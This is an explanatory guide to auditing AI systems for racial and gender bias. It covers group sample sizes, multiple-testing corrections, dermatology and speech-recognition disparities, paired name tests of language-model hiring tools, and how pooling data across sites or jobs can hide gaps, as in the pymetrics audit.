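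An error rate can also be based on far fewer people than the group contains. In *KAISEN*, an audit procedure for medical risk models, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the false negative rate, the share of cases a model misses, can be estimated only from patients who have the disease. If a test set includes 500 Black patients and 5% of them have the disease, the auditor has 25 people from whom to estimate that rate.

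### When a clean result means very little

Some groups are so small that no result could count as evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how many members a system must refuse before the difference is statistically significant. For example, if a tool refuses half of all applicants, chance alone would produce four refusals in a group of four about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even refusing all four members would not be a statistically significant difference.

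*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 0.15 in the data. A test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant result as "unresolved" and publishing its size, its raw gap, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

Roy and colleagues give three reasons an audit might find no disparity: none exists, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case. They tested their procedure on invented patients, for whom they knew the true disparities, and compared results across 15 characteristics such as race, income and insurance. The size of the raw gap was only moderately correlated with how often it was statistically significant (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to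 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data, so whether an audit reports a disparity as significant depends partly on how many people are in the group.

### Crossing race, gender and age

Groups get small quickly as characteristics are combined. If half of 1,000 people are women, 13% are Black and a fifth are over 60, about 13 will be Black women over 60, provided the characteristics are unrelated. By the rule of three, a system that made no mistakes on those 13 could still have an error rate above 20% for Black women over 60 in general.

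Recruiting enough people for every such group is expensive. Sony's FHIBE averages about 40 people in each of 50 intersectional groups. Raising that to 765 per group would require 38,250 people in total, which would cost about $14.5 million at Sony's cost of roughly $380 per person.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 24 independent tests of a fair system, each at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.002.

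The Bonferroni correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so it has less power. To detect a difference between error rates of 1% and 3%, each group needs about 1,500 people after a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, compared with 765 without a correction. An auditor who will publicly accuse a vendor over a single group has reason to use it anyway. Benjamini–Hochberg makes more sense for a first search, after which the auditor will retest any suspicious group on new data.

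When an audit's budget is too small to recruit enough people from every group, it is safest to recruit enough for the main comparisons and publish the other results with their wide confidence intervals.

### Skin-disease classifiers on darker skin

Programs that judge whether a skin lesion is cancerous did well on their developers' own test images. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on a new set, Diverse Dermatology Images. They started with biopsied lesions of Black patients at Stanford's clinics and, for each patient, looked for a light-skinned patient with the same diagnosis and gender, a similar age, and a photograph from the same three-year period. Because a laboratory had examined tissue from every lesion, the correct diagnoses did not depend on how a doctor read a photograph.

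The first version had 440 images, 208 of the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types and 207 of the two darkest. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a program scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Program | AUC on its own test images | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
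|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4% overall | 4% overall |

Some of the drop from the developers' figures is unsurprising, since doctors biopsy the lesions they are unsure about, which are hard cases. That probably doesn't explain the gap between light and dark skin, because the two groups were matched. Rare diseases explain part of the gap. When the researchers kept only common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC was about the same for both groups, but DeepDerm still found 71% of cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin.

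The percentages of cancers found are based on only 49 malignant lesions on light skin and 48 on dark skin. Even so, the differences for ModelDerm and DeepDerm across all diseases are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The AUC figures are less certain. HAM 10000's 95% intervals are 0.63 to 0.79 for light skin and 0.48 to 0.67 for dark skin. Although these overlap, a rough calculation from them puts the difference between 0.03 and 0.27, which excludes zero. Auditors should therefore calculate an interval for the difference instead of checking whether the two intervals overlap.

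A later version of the set had 656 images. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022) reported that dermatologists also did worse on images of dark skin. Further training on the new images closed the programs' gap in performance between light and dark skin. In the earlier study, three training methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups had failed without more varied images, so the lack of such images was probably a large part of the problem.

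Newer studies still find the gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled results from many studies, found an AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) tested SkinGPT-4, a model that describes and diagnoses skin conditions, and found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin tones. That figure is less certain because one dermatologist judged the answers. According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset is still small compared with the collections available for X-rays.

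### Speech recognition for Black speakers

Speech recognisers turn recordings into text, and the standard measure of their mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognition products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers matched 2,141 short clips of Black speakers from the interviews with 2,141 of white speakers by age, gender and clip length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product did best, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, at 45% and 23%.

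The averages understate how often the transcripts were useless. If a transcript with half its words wrong is unusable, transcription failed for 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. In *Gender Shades*, by contrast, women fared worst, so an auditor cannot assume that the same intersectional group will be worst served by every system.

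The gap seems to have come from the products' trouble with pronunciation, not with vocabulary or grammar. The products' vocabularies included nearly all the words that either group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' word sequences better than the white speakers'. When the researchers compared Black and white speakers saying identical phrases, the gap was just as large.

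The recordings of Black and white speakers came from separate collections made in different places, so sound quality could account for some of the gap. There is some evidence against this explanation. The recordings from Rochester, New York, and Princeville, North Carolina, came from the same collection of Black speakers, but the median error rate was 20% in Rochester and 38% in Princeville. The rate for white speakers in Sacramento was 18%. The Rochester speakers used fewer features of African American English, but there were only 13 of them, too few to represent the city.

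Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, controlled the recordings better by using speakers from one region who read the same word list. In 2022 they tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, and found average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. But each group had only four people. A single Black speaker with an error rate 20 points higher than the other three would account for the whole difference. Four hours of recordings can't make up for this, because an audit needs many speakers from a group before its results generalise to that group.

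Newer speech recognisers make far fewer mistakes, but most still make more for Black speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models on Fair-Speech, a benchmark with recordings from several ethnic groups. Every model had its highest error rate on Black speakers.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
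| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Qwen3 transcribes Black speakers slightly better than Whisper does, but its gap between groups is much larger. Whisper was the only one of the nine models without a significant gap, though a rough interval for its gap runs from −0.5 to 2.2 points, so a modest disparity is still possible. Progress for one group also may not extend to another. On Indian accents, the large version of Whisper did worse than a smaller one because it inserted words that nobody had said.

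### A breast-scan audit that pooled several hospitals

A test set can include every group and still mislead if the auditor combines data from different places. In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied 1,506 breast MRI scans of cancer patients from four collections. A program had outlined each tumour, and radiologists had drawn their own outlines. The researchers scored the overlap between the two outlines from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

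The program's average score was 0.81 for patients under 40 and 0.86 for those over 55. Only 23% of the patients were under 40, and a shortage of young patients in the training data could have explained the gap, so the researchers trained a new model on 349 patients from each of three age groups. The gap between the youngest and oldest shrank only from 0.053 to 0.040 and remained statistically significant. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which makes tumours harder for radiologists to outline too. Training on equal numbers of patients from each group therefore does not guarantee equal scores when one group's cases are harder.

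The pooled data showed no significant difference in overlap between ethnic groups. The share of each group's scans that ranked in the top quarter of scores differed by 3 percentage points overall, but by 10 points within one of the four collections.

An invented example shows how pooling can do this. Suppose a program outlines tumours well for the following shares of patients.

| | Majority patients | Minority patients |
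|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 80% |
| Hospital B | 60% | 50% |
| Share of the group treated at Hospital A | 50% | 80% |
| Both hospitals together | 75% | 74% |

The program performs 10 points worse for the minority at each hospital but only one point worse overall, because more of the minority's members go to the hospital where the program works well. An auditor with data from several sites should therefore also compare groups within each site.

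The 10-point figure is a good reason to collect more scans from that site, but it is weak evidence of the gap's exact size. Only about 86 of the 1,506 patients were Asian and 51 belonged to the smallest ethnic category, and dividing them among four collections leaves very few in each. The researchers published no confidence interval for the figure.

### An effect that English prompts missed

For an image generator, the test set is the list of written prompts the auditor submits. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight generators, four Western and four Chinese, for portraits of "a person", with no emotion specified or with one of six emotions. They collected 1,000 faces for each generator and prompt, 56,000 in all, and used a FairFace-trained classifier to estimate gender, race and age.

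With the neutral English prompt, 46.2% of the faces from Kolors, a Chinese generator, were women, which made it one of the most balanced of the eight. When the researchers wrote a neutral prompt in Chinese, the share fell to 0.3%. The other three Chinese generators showed no such effect. An auditor who tested only in English would have given Kolors a good result for gender, though users who write the neutral prompt in Chinese would almost never see a woman. The study does not establish the cause, but the researchers suggest that the Chinese training captions may have linked neutral words for a person with pictures of men, or that the developers balanced the output only for English.

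The study also shows why auditors should count intersectional groups directly. Of the 1,000 faces Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced with the neutral prompt, 17.2% were women, 13.9% were Black and 97.4% were young. If these traits were unrelated, about 23 of the faces would be young Black women, but only six were. The classifier often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, so the researchers merged them into one category and could not tell whether any of the three groups was missing.

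### A test set unlike the conditions of use

A system can pass a test and fail in practice because the test material was easier or cleaner than real cases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-imaging technology, cites a 2019 competition in which the best program's accuracy, averaged over diagnoses, was 82.0% on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found the best results in specialist clinics and the worst with smartphone photographs. Patients without easy access to a specialist are likely to rely most on the smartphone version.

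The cut-off that turns a score into a decision may not carry over to new data either. The HAM 10000 model detected 68% of cancers in its own test images but only 4% of those in Diverse Dermatology Images. Its AUC on the second set was 0.65, so its scores still ranked cancers above benign lesions more often than chance, but its cut-off classified most lesions as benign.

Speech recognisers have similar trouble outside their benchmarks. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five recognisers on conversational African American English. Two versions of a system called Kaldi had error rates of about 55%, compared with 16% to 23% on their own benchmark. The best of the five, a small version of Whisper, had an error rate of 28.5%. These figures show that a benchmark score may predict little about how a system performs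 on other speech. They do not measure a racial gap, because the test had no comparable set of white speakers.

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested Amazon's general transcription service on patients' conversations with visiting nurses. The median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A hospital that relied on the service for notes would have poor records of both groups, and worse ones of its Black patients.

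### Benchmarks that vendors tune to

Vendors can raise their scores on a public benchmark by training on it, or by trying many versions and keeping the best one. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions that are all truly 90% accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated. On a benchmark of 500 people, the best version will score about 92.5% by luck. On a group of 50 people within that benchmark, the best score will be about 97%, so a vendor can more easily appear to have fixed low accuracy for a small group than for a large one.

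Tuning also directs developers' effort towards the people the benchmarks include. Metzger and colleagues examined how the developers of 16 speech recognisers, released between 2021 and 2025, tested their systems in English. Mainstream American English was always included, but only 12 of 61 evaluations took any account of different accents. Developers therefore quickly notice when a new version gets worse for mainstream American speakers, but may miss the same decline for other speakers.

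The researchers then ran the 16 recognisers on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used. The recordings cover regional British and Irish accents and second-language accents, but not Black American speech. In each set, the researchers compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets. In one set, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier Whisper model's for speakers whose first language was Nkore, from Uganda. NVIDIA's Canary, which led a public ranking with an error rate of 5%, made nearly twice as many errors for some accents.

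Picking the worst-scoring accent in each set makes the gaps look larger than those a typical speaker would experience. The comparison still helps an auditor because it shows that a vendor's position in a public ranking is a poor guide to its performance for groups the ranking leaves out. The auditor can keep some test material private and also replace it from time to time.

### Right answers that are wrong for one group

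An audit can miss bias completely if the records it treats as correct are less accurate for one group, as arrest records may be. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 90 of those in group A but only 60 in group B. A program that flags exactly the diagnosed patients finds 100% of recorded cases in both groups, but it misses 10 sick people in group A and 40 in group B.

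A biased instrument can produce such records. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen, missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. An auditor who used those readings to check a hospital's warning system would count some of the sickest Black patients as healthy. Dermatologists' judgements of photographs carry a similar risk because they were less accurate on dark skin, so the biopsies behind Diverse Dermatology Images matter as much as its range of skin tones.

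More data does not correct errors in the original records. A sample ten times as large has a confidence interval about a third as wide, but it is centred on the same wrong number. It is often more useful to check a few hundred cases with a better method, such as a biopsy, a blood test or a second opinion from someone who doesn't know the patient's group, and compare how often the original records were wrong in each group.

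### What diverse data cannot fix

Critics of the push for broader data object that it treats bias as a shortage of examples. A system with plenty of examples from every group can still be designed to predict the wrong thing. The health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, and Roy and colleagues note that its overall performance figures did not reveal the disparity. Adding more Black patients to the data would have made its predictions of their costs more precise without making cost a better measure of illness.

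Face recognition software that is equally accurate for every race can still burden one race more than others. *Gender Shades* cites an investigation of 100 American police departments that found police were more likely to stop Black people and run face recognition searches on them. If the software wrongly matches one person in every 1,000 searches, whatever their race, a group that police search 5,000 times will have about five false matches, and a group they search 1,000 times will have about one. Better training images might reduce both numbers, but only a change in police practice would remove the difference. For some products, such as software whose makers claim it can recognise terrorists by their faces, the objection is to the use itself.

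The objection is right about the limits of data, but it does not justify a narrow test set. Further training on varied images closed the gap for the skin-disease programs, and nobody could have measured that gap without images of dark skin. Balanced training did not close the gap for young breast-cancer patients. An auditor usually cannot tell beforehand whether more varied or balanced training data will close a system's gap.

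Before recruiting anyone, the auditor should therefore find out what quantity the system predicts, whether that quantity is a fair substitute for what the decision is supposed to depend on, and how often the organisation applies the system to each group. If the system predicts the wrong quantity, the auditor should say so at the top of the report, even if the error rates turn out to be equal. Where a group is too small for a statistical test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking at the features the system uses and at documented practice. For instance, a rule that automatically rejects applicants from one neighbourhood is visible in the system's settings even if only three people from there have ever applied.

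## Running the test: outside queries, paired inputs and records of real decisions

An auditor can run the test in three ways: by sending queries to the system from outside, by giving it pairs of inputs that differ only in a sign of race or gender, or by analysing the decisions it has already made about real people. The choice usually depends on what access the auditor can get.

| Method | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
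|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | A user's account | How the outputs depict or treat each group, for the queries sent | Whether real users send such queries, and why the groups differ |
| Paired test | A user's account and control over the inputs | That the sign of race or gender changed the output | Whether real applicants from the two groups fare differently |
| Decision records | The company's logs, with people's race and gender | What happened to real people | Whether the system treated similar people differently |

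### Querying a system from outside

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four language models to invent profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, then compared the profiles' racial and ethnic makeup with government employment figures. The profiles underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9. They overrepresented Asian workers by 12 points and Hispanic workers by 17, and almost all the housekeepers were Hispanic.

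Three of the models generated 10,000 profiles for each occupation, which gives any percentage a margin of error of one point or less. DeepSeek's interface limited the researchers to 1,000, for a margin of about three points. But these margins apply only to a single wording of the request. The image generator Kolors drew almost no women when the prompt was in Chinese, which repeating the English prompt would not have revealed. After the first thousand answers, an auditor probably learns more from a new wording than from another thousand repeats.

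An audit's results also depend on whether the auditor sampled queries or searched for ones that reveal bias. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, researchers had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, and kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. When a scenario showed no such difference, they could replace it up to three times. If a fair system has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of four attempts, the chance of at least one is 19%, so false alarms can't explain most of the 506 cases. But because the researchers were searching for bias, their results don't show how common it is in everyday use.

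Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the answers are nearly repeatable. Van der Linden and colleagues left the temperature at its default because most users do. They also started a new conversation for each request, so that a model could not adjust an answer to offset an earlier one.

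An auditor who keeps the default should send some requests twice with nothing changed. Suppose a model reverses its decision on 6% of applicants when it gets an identical request again. If it also reverses 6% of decisions when the auditor swaps the names, the names may have had no effect.

The company may also update a model without changing the product's name. If the company offers dated versions, the auditor should request one and record which it was. Otherwise, it helps to finish quickly and to send the same small batch of queries on the first and last days to see whether the answers have changed.

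Terms of service often ban false accounts and automated queries, which outside auditors may need. Researchers who wanted to test job websites with fake profiles challenged the main American anti-hacking law in *Sandvig v. Barr*. In 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. The company can still close the auditor's account or sue for breach of contract. Getting permission avoids both risks, but asking for it warns the company that a test is coming.

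### A paired test of a model that ranks applicants

Suppose an employer has a language model rank ten applications for each job and interviews the top three. An auditor wants to know whether the applicants' apparent race affects the ranking.

To prepare the applications, the auditor collects realistic résumés for each job and removes names, pronouns and anything else that suggests race or gender. The résumés need not be equally good, because each will later appear under names from both groups. The auditor should also get the employer's actual instructions to the model, since using different instructions would test a different hiring tool.

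Paired inputs should differ in only one respect, but Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed several in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each model did the task twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

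The descriptive words alone could have produced that result, so the researchers tested them separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models. The words raised men's estimates for all four models, in both the ordinary recruiter's role and the senior expert's. The name, title and pronouns raised them for three models in the recruiter's role but only one in the expert's. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

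To choose names, the auditor can take first names from birth records and surnames from census tables. Each combination of race and gender needs its own list. The auditor then asks a sample of people to guess the race and gender of each name's owner, and drops names that many of them get wrong.

Keita and colleagues asked four of the models a similar question. Given the whole profile, including memberships and languages, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white ones only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A "white" name may therefore not signal race at all, in which case the test compares a group whose race is signalled with one whose race is not.

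**Names also suggest education, income and citizenship.** If the Black names on the list sound poorer than the white ones, the auditor may mistake a class effect for a racial one. The people who guess race from the names should also guess the parents' education and income, and the auditor should include both richer-sounding and poorer-sounding names for each race. The following result is invented.

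| Names | Share ranked in the top three |
|---|---|
| White, higher-income | 33% |
| White, lower-income | 29% |
| Black, higher-income | 31% |
| Black, lower-income | 27% |

The racial gap is two points within each income level, but an auditor who compared only higher-income white names with lower-income Black names would have reported a gap of six points.

*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a study of gender, avoids this problem by telling the models which candidate is male and which is female. This removes the class signal, but it could also let a model detect the test for bias, and real applications rarely state gender so plainly.

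A model might favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering ones, so the auditor needs to test many jobs from several occupations and separate the results by occupation.

When an audit compares rankings, the auditor shuffles the applications for each job, because a model may rank an application higher if it appears near the top of the input list. Five of the ten applications get Black names and five get white names. The auditor then runs the same list again, in the same order, with the two sets of names exchanged. Each résumé appears in the same position once with a Black name and once with a white name, so neither its quality nor its place in the list can explain a racial gap.

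With 1,000 jobs and two runs each, there are 6,000 places in the top three. If applicants with Black names get 2,760 of them and applicants with white names get 3,240, the selection rates are 27.6% and 32.4%, and the impact ratio is 0.85. The places are not independent, because each applicant who gets one keeps another applicant out. To get a confidence interval, the auditor can draw 1,000 jobs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap between the two rates, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

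### How one yes-or-no test worked

Many tools accept or reject each applicant separately, which makes the analysis simpler. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time, with the temperature set to zero, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

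Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Only pairs with different answers say anything about bias. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate got a "yes", and c is the number in which only the Black candidate did, McNemar's test compares them:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the result would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the result was 186. The gap between the two groups' callback rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

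| Model | Released | White callback rate minus Black rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models that favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

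Gao and colleagues think the training that companies use to make models behave well first reversed the old bias and later removed it. This explanation fits the figures for OpenAI's three models, but the researchers did not test it, and their panel contains only one model from 2023. The evidence is firmer that audit results for one model may not apply to another. An employer could not have relied on an audit of GPT-3.5-turbo to judge GPT-4o-mini, and a result for Meta's small Llama model would not have held for its larger one.

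The same percentage-point gap matters more when callback rates are low. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 57% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.95. If it accepts 10% and 7%, the gap is still three points but the ratio is 0.70.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

Results from other studies point in several directions. Keita and colleagues summarise some of them:

- An and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured white over Hispanic applicants in emails announcing hiring decisions.
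- An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. It gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Most recent work on gender finds that models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites two such studies. One, by Rozado, tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured women. In the other, JobFair, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The salary estimates in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, however, favour men.

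The results differ partly because the studies tested different decisions. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to call back, while the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' study gave men higher salaries. The two studies may have used different versions, and the salary study added the gendered descriptions. Still, a model could easily select more women for interviews but offer them lower salaries, and an audit of interviews alone would detect only the advantage to women.

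The wording of the prompt also affects the results. The acceptance rates that An and colleagues measured shifted across 820 versions of their prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once they added realistic details about the job. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design affects its results about as much as race and gender do.

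Opposite effects can also cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so the net gap of three points understates how often a name decided the outcome. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the candidate's name, but the praise and criticism did, mostly in the extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions were unstable in both directions, which a comparison of averages could miss. An auditor should therefore publish b and c, the counts in each direction, as well as the difference between them.

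Given this evidence, it is reasonable to expect that an applicant's name will sometimes change a language model's answer. Nobody can say in general whether the models favour or penalise Black applicants or women, so it makes sense to test the particular tool to find out.

### A short list of names is a small sample of people

The names in a paired test stand in for people, so a short list of names has the same weakness as a test set with few members of a group. Sending each name to a model thousands of times does not enlarge the sample. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment used nine first names for each combination of race and gender.

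The arithmetic shows why. Suppose the auditor uses k names from one group and sends each n times. The uncertainty in the group's average result is roughly:

standard error = √( v / k + w / (k × n) )

Here v measures how much the results vary between names, and w measures how much they vary between queries with the same name. Running more queries with the same names shrinks only the part of the error that comes from w. If results typically differ by four points from one name to another, a test with four names has a standard error of at least two points, even after a million queries. With 100 names, the standard error can fall to 0.4 points.

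Suppose a model lowers the score for one of four Black names by eight points and leaves the other three scores unchanged. The average penalty is two points, which the auditor might report as bias against Black applicants in general. Reporting results for each name, or leaving out one name at a time, would show that the penalty came from a single name. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each group, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

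A long list of names can still leave out many people. Distinctively Black names signal race clearly, but many Black Americans have names that are just as common among white Americans. Nigerian and Ethiopian immigrants may have names that no standard list includes. A test whose "Asian" names are all Chinese provides little evidence of how applicants called Patel or Nguyen are treated. Keita and colleagues note that most studies of language models cover white, Black, Hispanic and sometimes Asian applicants, although field experiments have also found discrimination against Arab applicants. Their own study added Arab and Native American profiles but used only two sets of pronouns, so it did not test how models treat nonbinary applicants.

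The auditor should conclude only that the tool ranks applicants with these kinds of names lower. The test doesn't show whether the tool does the same to Black applicants with other names, whose race it might infer from a college or an address.

### What pymetrics promised, and what its auditors checked

A paired test uses invented applicants. To learn what happened to real ones, an auditor needs the company's records, which few outsiders get. The main exception is pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with games. A paid audit, an analysis by its own staff and an independent study reached different conclusions about much the same product.

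Each pymetrics model recommends applicants who play 12 or 16 short games in much the same way as the employer's current staff. The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. To check, it ran each new model on more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group. If a model failed, the company kept adjusting it or abandoned it.

In 2020 pymetrics paid for a Northeastern University team to audit that promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The team received the source code and the working files for seven completed models, including the full data for one. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for two genders and five racial groups, and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They also posed as a dishonest employer by feeding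 in distorted data about its staff, but could not produce a biased model that passed the checks.

The auditors found weak points. The software did not stop an employee from uploading an untested model, so pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee. Some groups also left more games unfinished than others, and pymetrics filled in the missing results with the median player's. The auditors tried other ways of filling them in, and the model still passed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within the limits they had set out.

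The company's own researchers later examined 60 models that had screened about 400,000 real applicants. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates, but the standard deviation was 0.10. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about a tenth of the models would have been below 0.8.

### The same applications, job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled all the applications, they reached the same conclusion as the company. Selection rates across the four largest groups ranged from 52.5% for Black applicants to 58.3% for white applicants, and every impact ratio was above 0.8.

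They then calculated the ratios separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had given their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction for many tests | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
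| Extra recommendations if those positions had selected the group at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The affected positions were a small share of the total but attracted many applicants. The third and fourth rows need care because the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports percentages of applications as percentages of applicants.

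According to Fortune (2026), the researchers did not dispute the company's arithmetic but argued that the company had asked the wrong question. People apply for particular jobs, not to pymetrics in general. American guidelines on adverse impact also called for separate records for each job, though New York City's audit rules let vendors pool data from several employers.

### How pooling hides a gap

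Stanford HAI uses the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs to illustrate the problem. The figures below are invented.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71, against white applicants |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60, against Black applicants |
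| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each job has a gap of 20 points, about four times what chance would typically produce, but the pooled figures show no gap. The tool has steered Black applicants away from the better-paid work, yet a vendor could report a perfect ratio from the pooled figures.

In the pymetrics data, only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so large opposite gaps can't have offset each other much. Combining the positions probably hid the large gaps mainly by averaging them with many small ones. Grouping the positions by occupation hid the gaps almost as well. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation in which any group's ratio fell below 0.8. The ratios there were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, each based on at most ten positions.

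The method could exaggerate the job-by-job results because it compares each group with whichever group had the highest rate in that position, and the highest of several rates is partly luck. But measured the same way, white applicants faced adverse impact in under 0.5% of positions, so such luck can explain little of the 10.62% for Black applicants.

The records also showed how the same person fared with different employers, which no test with invented applicants could show. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 4% got no recommendation, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. By contrast, the rejections looked independent in a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. A biased model that many employers share could therefore reject the same people repeatedly.

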